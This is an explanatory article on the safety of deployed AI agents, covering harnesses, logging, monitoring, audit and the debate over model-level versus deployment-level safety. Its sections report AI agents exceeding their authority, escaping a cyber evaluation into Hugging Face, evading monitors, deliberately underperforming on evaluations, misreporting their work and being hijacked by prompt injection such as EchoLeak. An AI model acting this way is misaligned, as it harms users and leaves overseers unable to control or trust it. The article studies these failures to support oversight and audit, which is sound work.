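# The safety of deployed AI agents: observation, monitoring and audit

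## What an AI agent is, and what it means to observe, monitor and audit one

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Unlike a chatbot that stops after answering a question, an agent can query a database, change a file, send a message or make a payment, then use the result to choose its next action. Coding, research and general office assistants now work this way.

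An agent's mistakes therefore reach beyond the conversation. A person can check an answer before relying on it, but a wrong action, such as deleting a file or sending a letter, has already taken effect. Whoever runs an agent needs a way to catch harmful actions early and to work out afterwards what happened and who is responsible. Often two organisations share that job. The developer trains the model or builds the agent, and the deployer runs it for its own purposes or for users.

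### The parts of an agent

Engineers often define an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness, which many safety researchers call the scaffold, is the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and stores its memory. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, traces the definition's popularity to articles that Trivedy wrote for the software company LangChain early in 2026.

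The model has a narrow role in an agent. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes it as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*, where the context is mostly text. The model retains nothing between calls, so the scaffold must put anything the next step needs back into the context.

Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, identifies four elements that a scaffold needs at minimum. The scaffold runs a loop of reasoning, action and observation, without which the system would answer once and stop. It gives the model tools for perceiving and changing something outside itself. It manages the context by selecting what to include and what to drop. It also contains at least one control that works whether or not the model follows its instructions, such as a limit on the number of steps or ordinary code that checks the result. Macedo includes the control because an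 agent that hits an obstacle will sometimes report a success that never happened, and an instruction in the prompt is a weak defence against that.

An agent's memory is the notes, files or databases that outlast a session, so text stored last month can affect an action today. Permissions set the agent's delegated authority, meaning what the user or deployer has allowed it to do on their behalf. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes settings of "always allow", "needs approval" and "block" for each action, so that an agent may read a calendar freely but must ask before it sends an invitation. The post divides an agent into slightly different parts: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment in which the agent runs. It uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails.

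*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a United Nations University report (Liu, 2026), distinguishes agents from workflows by who decides the order of the steps. In a workflow, the developer writes the sequence in code and the model fills in certain steps. In an agent, the developer writes only the conditions, and the model chooses the sequence as it runs. Records matter so much for agents because an inspector can read a workflow's steps in its code before anyone runs it, but can learn an agent's steps only after the run, from whatever record someone kept.

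### One task, step by step

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary office task in which a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have.

The run might begin like this, following the cycle that Liu and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describe in much the same way:

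1. The scaffold assembles the context: the deployer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request, descriptions of the available tools and anything relevant from memory.
2. The model generates text that contains a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its inputs. Here it asks the database for one customer's record.
3. The scaffold finds the call in the output and checks it against the permissions. It runs the call, refuses it or asks a person.
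4. The scaffold executes the call and appends the customer's record to the context.
5. The model continues from the longer context and produces its next call, this time to the outside service.

The cycle repeats as the agent writes the draft and sends it. It ends when the model gives a final answer instead of making another call, as in the test agent that *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) documents, or when the agent reaches a limit that the scaffold enforces. When a long task fills the context, the scaffold replaces older material with a summary. Every later action depends on that summary, so Liu wants deployers to keep the summaries as records too.

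The model can reach the database and the mail server only through the scaffold, so the scaffold is the natural place to record, check or block its actions. The employee's request and the outside service's reply end up in the same context, and a model may treat text in the reply as an instruction. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in web pages, emails or data, a technique known as prompt injection.

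The leaked email has several possible causes. The employee may have asked for something ambiguous, or the database may have returned more fields than the task needed. The outside service's reply may have contained a hidden command. The permissions may have been too broad, or the model may have misjudged what belonged in the message.

In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak, after the researchers reported it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) reviewed the public advisories in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* and could establish that the scaffold had failed to filter the email. But without activity logs and the model's written reasoning, they could not determine whether the model mistook the hidden text for a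 user's request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway.

### Logs, observability, monitoring and audit

A log is a stored record of events. Ezell and colleagues want an agent's log to cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including prompts, outside data, the model's reasoning and tool calls, with timestamps and version identifiers. A trace links the events of one run, showing their order and which events caused which.

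A bare log of the email run might record only that the agent queried customer records and sent an email. Nian and colleagues imagine what such a log could leave out: the agent first tried to send a different email, a policy check blocked it, the agent changed the content and tried again, and a person approved the second attempt. From the bare log alone, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked around a rule.

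Observability is the degree to which an operator can work out what an agent did, and why, from the data it leaves. The term is standard in software engineering. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that develops tools for collecting such data, describes it as understanding a system from the outside without knowing its inner workings. Developers must first write the code so that it emits logs, traces and metrics. For agents, *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of data: an entry for every model call, tool call, memory access and branching decision; traces that link each action to its causes; and totals such as step counts and error rates.

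Monitoring means checking an agent's activity during a run or soon after it, so that someone can intervene. The program that does the checking, called the monitor, is often itself a model. In the email case, it could compare the draft with the customer's record and hold the message for a person to review. After the message is sent, a monitor can only help someone notice a mistake sooner.

An audit usually starts from a complaint or a question. The auditor reconstructs the behaviour from evidence, checks it against a rule and assigns responsibility. Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that are easily confused. Accountability, the goal, means that someone can determine whether the system complied with policy and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence to determine this, and auditing is the work of doing so. In their view, no agent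 system can be accountable without auditability. They divide auditability into five conditions, including that nobody can alter the record unnoticed.

A company can have good observability and still fail an audit. Suppose it requires a person to approve every email containing customer data. Its dashboard lists every prompt and the name of every tool, which its engineers find adequate for fixing faults, but it has no field for approvals. An auditor therefore cannot establish whether the company followed its rule. The engineers may also not mind if the log can be edited, but a customer whose data leaked has more reason to object.

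Authors use the term "auditing" differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) reserves it for scrutiny before deployment and uses "forensics" for investigation after an incident. Much of the paper's discussion of forensics applies to audits as Nian and colleagues use the term.

### Who holds the evidence

When the complaint arrives, the company probably won't have all the information it needs to investigate. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigators by what they can access, from the developer, who can examine the model's internals, to the outsider, who can see only its behaviour. Ezell and colleagues add that an investigation also needs details held by users and information about tools. For the email, access is divided roughly as follows.

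| Party | What it typically holds | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's weights (its learned parameters), training data and version history; for a model it hosts, inputs and outputs for a limited time | Which model version ran, and whether its training helps explain the disclosure |
| Deployer | System prompt, scaffold settings, activity logs, tool-call traces, document stores | The database query, the drafts, the policy checks and any approval |
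| User | The original intention, the accounts and permissions given to the agent, local settings | What the employee wanted and what access the employee had given |
| Tool provider | Its own server records, the tool's version, errors and state | The query that reached the outside service and the reply it returned |
| Outside party | Inputs, outputs and timing visible from outside | The email and its time of arrival |

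The evidence a party holds limits what it can conclude about an agent's behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a hypothetical case, though they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their method across a set of real investigations. In the case, a financial firm's agent steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The developer can link the behaviour to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm, working from logs and traces, reaches medium confidence about how the deployment behaved. The regulator sees only the outputs and reaches low confidence, partly because the developer has since updated the model. Developers also depend on deployers, whose records may reveal failures that the developer's own evaluations did not anticipate, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out.

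Some kinds of evidence also disappear faster than others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank nine kinds, starting with the shortest-lived, the contents of processor memory, which may vanish within a single request. The assembled context comes next, then tool calls in transit. Weights and training data last longest. A deployer can usually recover the short-lived evidence only if it was already recording before the incident, while the durable evidence tends to stay with the developer, where the party first harmed cannot reach it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that in an attack, a manipulated context may exist only briefly before or during a run. If a hidden command in the outside service's reply caused the leak, and the scaffold did not save the reply, the service may hold the only remaining copy.

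Retention rules further limit how long records are available. In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. By the time someone complains in the sixth week, the developer's copy could therefore be gone. The EU AI Act, whose obligations take effect in stages, sets a minimum retention period for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Agentic process evidence* (2026), the provider and deployer must each keep the logs under their own control for at least six months, subject to data-protection law, but the Act defines no format for the record of an agent session.

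*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that logging user data raises privacy concerns and that attackers can sometimes recover identities from pseudonymised data. In the email case, a complete log would contain a second copy of the leaked information. The deployer may also be unable to capture some material, such as context that users supply themselves.

### Model or agent

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to focus on the model, the deployed agent or both. The argument for focusing on the model is that its judgement drives every step of the agent's cycle. Anthropic observes that most policy discussion centres on the model, but argues that behaviour also depends on the harness, tools and environment. Liu wants institutions to evaluate the model and scaffold together. Nian and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model, one that reliably behaves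 as people intend, could not be audited inside an agent that keeps poor records. Their claim is about finding out what an agent did and does not address how often a well-aligned model would do harm, so someone who puts the model first could accept it and still spend most of their effort on training.

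## The case for making the model safe first

Most AI safety work has focused on the model. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) contrast this with older safety engineering, which they call downstream safety. An engineer assessing a self-driving car, for example, starts with the roads, speed limits and weather it will encounter. They describe most work on large language models as upstream safety, which deals with what a model can do and what its developer can change, mostly without reference to a particular use.

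### Why start with the model

Many deployments can use the same model, and any improvement in the model reaches all of them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 for ChatGPT subscribers, for software developers and through the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, a Russian news report. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the share of indirect prompt injections the model resisted in an internal test rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The company in the earlier email example would get that protection without changing its scaffold.

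There are also few developers to supervise. McDermid and colleagues recount that sixteen major developers agreed to publish safety frameworks after government summits in the UK and South Korea. A regulator can question sixteen companies in some depth, but it would struggle to inspect every business that connects a model to a mail server. Most of those businesses cannot retrain the model or examine its weights anyway.

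Testers can run the same test on successive models before the public has access to them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, spent five months building a simulated company network for hacking tests. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all twelve attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Real incidents rarely allow such a comparison, because each happens once, in a setting that investigators may be unable to rebuild.

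A model's weights contain any dangerous knowledge it has learned. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model and run it in a scaffold with no filters or monitoring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this as a reason for delaying an open model in 2025: "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. Any protection that survives publication has to be in the weights themselves. One method is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. AISI assessed this for open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable if someone trains the model further. Every copy also has any bad aims that training left in the model, such as a tendency to mislead its users.

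The last reason matters most to people who worry about much more capable systems. Permission checks, monitors and sandboxes (isolated environments meant to confine an agent) only restrain a model that cannot get round them. McDermid and colleagues describe several arguments a developer might use to show that a model is safe. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the measures around the model will prevent such an outcome. A trustworthiness argument is that the model will behave well even though it could cause a catastrophe. As capability grows, the inability argument fails first. If the control measures then fail too, avoiding serious harm depends only on the model's own aims.

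There is some evidence that controls weaken in this way. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. The testers had told the model to do this, so the result doesn't show how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer.

But this argument also raises a problem for its proponents, because a model that can deceive a monitor may also be able to deceive a test. In the same adversarial work, OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. Putting alignment first therefore depends on methods for establishing a model's aims that do not rely on it behaving well during tests.

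### How the focus became policy

Company frameworks set out procedures based on these reasons. McDermid and colleagues examined the frameworks that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published by 2024. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels", points at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the developer adds protections. They covered a model's ability to acquire resources and run more copies of itself, help create biological threats, automate cyberattacks and speed up AI research. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered similar capabilities and added persuasion. In both frameworks, the developer evaluates the model, compares the result with a threshold and applies the corresponding safeguards.

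OpenAI followed this procedure with Astra. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. It encrypted the stored model, tightened access, monitored all use of the model with tools and required the model to pass alignment evaluations before staff could use it. It also paused any internal work that did not meet the new rules. On 3 September, it released Astra as its first model at the Critical level.

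The trigger was a property of the model, while much of what followed applied to the system around it. The trigger also partly involves that system, since OpenAI explains the Critical level by what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", which describes an agent.

Developers also report on safety one model at a time, in documents called system cards. OpenAI's card for Astra covers tests on harmful requests, prompt injection, alignment and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. OpenAI ran many of these tests without its production safeguards, so that the scores would reflect the model alone. On 29 September it added an appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents powered by Astra, rather than giving them their own card.

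The EU's AI Act also regulates models themselves. Every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation duties, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Engineers estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, operations, which is above the threshold.

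The main advantage of the compute threshold is that a regulator can apply it before anyone deploys the model. However, it cannot distinguish an agent that reads a calendar from one that makes payments if both run on the same model. The Act regulates uses separately, through its rules for high-risk systems, which include duties to keep logs.

### O'Keefe's argument

The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe makes a more modest case for work on models in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). He was responding to *AI safety is not a model property*, an article in AI as Normal Technology in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. O'Keefe thought they made important points and some mistakes. He holds that safety is a model property in the sense that it sometimes makes sense to intervene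 on the model, while other interventions belong at the level of the system or the deployment context.

He offers no formula for choosing the level. The choice takes skill and careful thought about when in the life of a deployment an intervention would work best, and he thinks it is unhelpful to rule out either level entirely.

This approach settles some cases fairly easily. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous is hazardous in nearly any deployment, and controls outside the weights do nothing once the weights are public, which favours addressing the risk in training. The deployer should set the limit on an agent's payments, because the right limit differs between a bakery and a bank and ordinary code can enforce it.

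Prompt injection needs work at both levels. If each attempt against Astra had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the failure rate in OpenAI's test, the probability that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeded would be 1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 88%. This figure is only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent and differ from those in OpenAI's test. Training has made each attack much less likely to work, but a persistent attacker may still get through. What the attacker can then reach depends on the permissions the deployer gave the agent.

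O'Keefe's claim justifies some work on models, but it doesn't show that making the model safe should generally come first. That conclusion needs another premise, most plausibly that the checks around a model will fail as models improve.

### The evidence from 2026

If the model matters as much as this view implies, different models in the same surroundings should behave differently. AISI ran a test of this kind on Astra before its public release, using a simulated cybersecurity task with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra went outside its task and completed an unrequested harmful action in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did.

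The gap between the two newer models is large, at more than four to one. How much of it is due to the models depends on whether they were tested in the same set-up. AISI presents the result as a comparison with previous OpenAI models in simulation, which suggests that they were. But neither AISI's short summary nor the Help Net Security report specifies whether each model had the same scaffold, tools, instructions and step limit. The Help Net Security report also omits the number of runs, so readers cannot estimate how much of the gap might be due to chance. The figures are good evidence that the models differ, but weaker evidence of the size of the difference.

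AISI then changed the instructions to explicitly limit the task to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed the harmful action. A deployer could not have relied on a clear instruction to prevent it, which supports the case for fixing the problem in training.

OpenAI's own testing ranked the two models in the opposite order. The Insider describes an internal test that OpenAI modelled on an incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without the usual safeguards, Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of cases and Astra in none. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for citing these figures but omitting independent findings that appear in the system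 card.

A third comparison comes from an AISI cyber evaluation with live internet access, in which some agents acted against real outside systems. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of them. One of those runs used Sol and the other nine used Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Test | What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | Compared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI simulation | Runs with a completed, unrequested harmful action | 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
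| OpenAI internal test | Cases in which the model exceeded its authority | 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| AISI evaluation with internet access | Runs with at least one out-of-scope action | 1 of 35 (3%) | Mythos 5: 9 of 43 (21%) |

All three comparisons support the claim that the choice of model matters, but they do not support a single safety ranking, since Sol looks much better than Astra in one test and much worse in another. This may be because Astra learned to avoid the kind of situation that had already caused a scandal. OpenAI strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face incident, and its internal test imitated that incident. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how its alignment evaluations relate to training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own simulation.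 It found past incidents valuable for designing tests, but called detecting new kinds of failure an urgent and open problem.

Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026, after internal tests of this sort. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as quoted by Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in testing the model sometimes carried on without asking the user for permission, relied on outside tools when that was unsafe and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI also faced a trade-off, because it wanted a model that would persist with difficult tasks, and persistence can lead an agent to exceed its authority.

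This is probably the best example of what a model-first approach can achieve. A single decision by one company kept the fault out of every product that would have used the model. Deployers would otherwise have had to notice the fault in their own logs, and the inaccurate reports would have made that harder.

It is less clear how strict the test was, because neither Rai nor Mint gives a score or a pass mark. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages of its system card, which say that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had held back GPT-6.1. Without the scores,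 an outsider cannot tell whether the successor improved on GPT-6.1 in this respect or OpenAI accepted more of the same fault.

### What a test before release cannot know

A developer can test whether a model tends to stay within its authority, but the deployer decides what that authority is, usually after the test. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before it acted, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The model sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In a company, whether such a reply counts as approval depends on who sent it and what that person may authorise. A tester can make up a rule for the test, but the company's actual rule may differ or be unwritten.

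AISI ran into this difficulty in its evaluation with internet access. The prompt named the networks that the agents could attack but did not explain how they could and could not use the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI identified that omission as a possible contributing cause. Some of the apparent difference in how well the models keep to limits may come from how each one fills gaps in its instructions.

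The developer also can't know all the data the agent will handle. During testing, it has no access to the customer database in the email example, and the notes that the agent will later keep in its memory haven't been written yet. OpenAI tried to get closer to real conditions by simulating more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. These tasks are more realistic than invented scenarios, but they still reflect one software company's habits and files, so applying the result to a hospital's records office would require a separate argument.

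Combining tools creates a further problem. Reading a customer's record is harmless in most offices, and so is sending an email, but an agent that can do both can leak the record. Deployers also connect new tools after release, and outside services change how they respond. A post on Futurium, a discussion site of the European Commission, argues that the cases inspected before release are inevitably a tiny fraction of those that occur in use.

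Defenders of the model-first view can reasonably reply that a test only has to establish good habits. A careful employee takes good habits to an unfamiliar office, and a model that asks when its authority is unclear could cope with permissions that its developer never imagined. But the habit may not carry over from the test to the deployment. One reason for doubt is the reversed order of Sol and Astra. Another is that models can recognise tests, which AISI named as the main limitation of its simulation. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra had.

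Safety engineers have had a similar problem with physical parts. Some car standards let a manufacturer analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues, one of whom advised on an electric motor of this kind, found that difficult in practice. The motor might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and covering every possible arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. The developer of a general-purpose model has far more arrangements to consider, while a company that runs a single email agent, with a known database and a known list of people who can approve a message, can analyse one actual design.

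## The case for treating the deployed agent as the thing to make safe

People who would start with the deployed agent argue that a model often lacks the facts that determine whether an action is safe or harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor made an early version of this argument in 2024, in the AI as Normal Technology article that prompted Cullen O'Keefe's reply. They hold that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningful only if it specifies where and how someone will use the model.

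Their main example is phishing. A phishing email might tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker never shows the model. So a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Disinformation poses the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. A model trained to guess users' purposes will help some attackers and turn away some honest users.

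Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, where the attacks arrive. They also expect companies to find it easier to detect misuse after the event than to prevent it in training. An analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account, and sometimes the attack itself, while the model has to judge each query as it comes. They acknowledged that there was little reliable evidence on how well such detection worked, because developers published little about it.

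The argument in "AI safety is not a model property" is narrower than the title suggests. It mainly concerns misuse, and the article says it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. The article also accepts that models should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, because it is harmful whatever anyone does with it.

This argument applies differently to agents. An agent that writes the phishing email, builds the web page and collects the passwords has context that the model in the example lacked, because it carries out the whole scheme. When an agent works for an honest user, it more often lacks information about what is permitted. The email agent described earlier can read a customer's record and the recipient's address but have no information about whether this employee may send the record to that address.

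### How a safety engineer would approach an agent

McDermid and colleagues describe downstream safety as starting from the setting in which a system is used. Their example is a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers would limit the force it can apply. In the factory it mostly endangers maintenance staff, and the best protection may be a way to disable its autonomy before they start work.

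The engineer first identifies a hazard, a situation that could lead to harm, and then works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A set of prompts helps the engineer think of ways a system might depart from its intended behaviour: it omits something, does something unintended, does too much or does the wrong thing. For the email agent, these could be failing to send a required notice, sending an email nobody wanted, including more of the customer's record than the reply needs, or writing to the wrong person.

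The engineer then designs the system so that no single fault produces the hazard, but two safeguards may still fail together. If the company uses one model to write the email and a second to check it, both may overlook the same mistake, especially if they share training data.

McDermid and colleagues don't want deployers' safety analyses to replace tests of models. They would like those analyses to use developers' findings about how models fail, and they doubt that established methods alone can handle general-purpose models. But they point out that downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours or operations, while developers have published tests in which tens of percent of jailbreaks succeed. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used.

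### The authority argument

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) turns the problem of permission into a general theory of agent safety. It starts with chatbots. If a chatbot defames someone or explains how to build a weapon, the text itself is harmful, no matter who asked for it. A developer can collect labelled examples and train the model to refuse similar requests, which withholds the harmful text.

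Li and Zhao compare the authority an action *a* uses, auth(*a*), such as the power to delete any account, with the authority the user has granted, *A*. The action is over-privileged when auth(*a*) is not contained in *A*. Its safety also depends on provenance, meaning whether the agent is carrying out the user's wishes or an instruction that an attacker planted. For example, the tool call delete_user(7731) looks the same whether an administrator ordered the deletion or a malicious web page did. They conclude that no test of the output alone can tell the two cases apart.

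Refusal is also too blunt for actions. If the email agent refuses to answer the customer, it fails the employee, and if it attaches the whole record, it exceeds its authority. The company wants a reply that contains only the necessary details. Li and Zhao therefore require three things of an action:

- Competence, *C*: the action accomplishes what the user intended.
- Restraint, *R*: auth(*a*) ⊆ *A*, so the action stays within the granted authority.
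- Resistance, *B*: the action does not follow an attacker's instructions.

Under this definition, an action is "aligned" only if all three conditions hold (*C* ∧ *R* ∧ *B*). Many safety tests measure only whether a model refuses malicious requests and complies with harmless ones. Such a test gives the same score to an agent that searches one folder and an agent that opens the whole account for the same purpose, because both complied with a harmless request.

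Li and Zhao would therefore check each tool call when the scaffold receives it. A program outside the model would store the permissions granted to the agent, compare each call with them, and then allow the call, narrow it or ask a person. They also argue that developers could then remove the defences they train into models, which Li and Zhao think do more harm than good.

The argument has a gap. Li and Zhao show that the output alone is not enough to tell whether an action is authorised, but a model chooses its action after reading its whole context, which may include the user's request and the company's rules. They only assert that the authorisation is missing from the context too. Whether it is missing depends on the deployment, so the claim needs experimental support.

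### The experiments on defence training

Li and Zhao rely on three studies, all of which they wrote or co-wrote, so the evidence comes from one research group.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on prompts labelled "benign" or "attack". In many such datasets, the attacks share superficial features, such as appearing late in the prompt or using certain words. Li and Zhao report that adding one word associated with attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, and that the models rejected up to 90% of harmless reasoning placed late in a prompt. These are the worst results, so they show that models can rely on superficial features but not how much this matters in typical use.

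In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested agents rather than single prompts. They gave small open models 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with a limit of ten steps. They also tested the models on 289 attacks and 61 harmless technical texts. They compared models that had no extra defence training with versions trained to resist prompt injection by three methods: StruQ, which marks off instructions from data; SecAlign, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses; and Meta's version of SecAlign.

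| Model | Defence training | Valid first action | Tasks completed | Attacks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% | 26.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% | 12.8% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% | 18.0% |
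| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% | 6.6% |

The agent takes its first action before reading any outside data, so a failure there cannot be a reaction to an attack. StruQ and SecAlign clearly reduced these models' ability to act, and on Llama 3 they also made attacks more likely to succeed. Meta's version of SecAlign barely reduced that ability, but it refused fewer attacks than Llama 3.1 without the defensive training, which refused 79.6%.

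Some of Li and Zhao's more dramatic claims need correction. They say a bad first step sets off a chain of failed retries, but Llama 3 with StruQ failed at the first step in more than three-quarters of its tasks and still completed four-fifths of the full set. In a later paper, they report timeouts rising from 13% to as much as 99%, but this compares Llama before SecAlign training with Mistral after it. With SecAlign, Llama's timeouts rose from 13.4% to 36.1% and Mistral's from 49.5% to 99.0%.

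The attack figures also conflict. If Llama 3 with StruQ refused 37.4% of attacks, at most 62.6% can have succeeded. But the success rates for the three types of attack are 68%, 78% and 86%, so their average must be at least 68%. Either one set of figures contains an error or the two sets were counted differently. The conflict matters because the later paper apparently uses the middle figure in its opening example, where a defended model deletes a user's account in 78% of such attacks.

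The study shows that defence training can make a model less safe, but not that training can never make an agent's actions safer. Llama 3 without defence training refused most attacks, even with no outside program specifying what the user had authorised, so it had already learned something useful. Some attacks sought harmful text, such as realistic dialogue about hacking for a novel, and so did not test authority. The models are also tiny by current standards. GPT-6 Astra's record in OpenAI's injection test suggests that a capable agent can learn a good deal of resistance.

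### Can the deployer write the grant into the context?

A defender of the model-first view could reply that the deployer can give the model any missing information about what the user has authorised.

The user's request often establishes what an agent is authorized to do. *MobileGrail* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, treats that request as the source of the agent's authority. A user might ask an agent to find their hotel's address and add it to a calendar event. The agent is authorized to take the address from the booking confirmation, because that fills in a missing detail. If the confirmation also contains an instruction to forward the itinerary to a stranger, the user's request does not authorize the agent to follow it. A model can work this out from the text it receives, which contradicts the claim that authority is always absent from that text.

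*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the last of the three studies, tested whether models stay within limits that they can read. It used "skills", which are reusable written instructions that describe a type of task, its limits and the usual tools. In one task, ten models chose among 20 skills for each of 600 requests about email, online shopping or files. The models failed to choose a suitably limited skill in 35.5% to 52.7% of cases, though they had no instruction to prefer the least powerful one.

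In the other task, which bears directly on the reply, the researchers assigned the model a skill, gave it the full document with the skill's limits in plain language, and asked which tools it would use for each of 1,543 requests. The models failed in 45.2% to 66.6% of cases. The failure rate was 4.5% to 50.9% on straightforward requests, 75.0% to 97.8% when a broader tool was more convenient, and 71.1% to 96.0% when the request was close to the skill's limits. Li and colleagues conclude that "stated authority limits behave like advisory text".

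That conclusion is too strong, because *FORTIS* counts a choice as over-privileged if it includes any tool outside the smallest sufficient set. Choosing an unnecessary read-only tool would count, even if the skill document allowed it. The benchmark therefore measures whether a model uses more than it needs, while Li and Zhao's theory concerns whether it uses more than the user granted. For example, an employee who gives an agent access to a whole mailbox has authorised a broad search, even if a narrow one would do.

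Another reason for caution is that the models only named tools and did not run them. The main results also include no run without the skill document, so readers can't tell how much the written limits helped. Empty or unreadable answers also count as failures. Li and Zhao's summary that models abstain in under 1.5% of cases is wrong for four of the ten models, including GPT-5.4, which gave no usable answer 22.8% of the time.

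*FORTIS* is good evidence that models tend to choose broader tools than a task requires. AISI's test of Astra is better evidence about explicit limits, which the model occasionally broke. Written limits on what an agent may do probably help, but a deployer cannot rely on them where a single violation would be serious.

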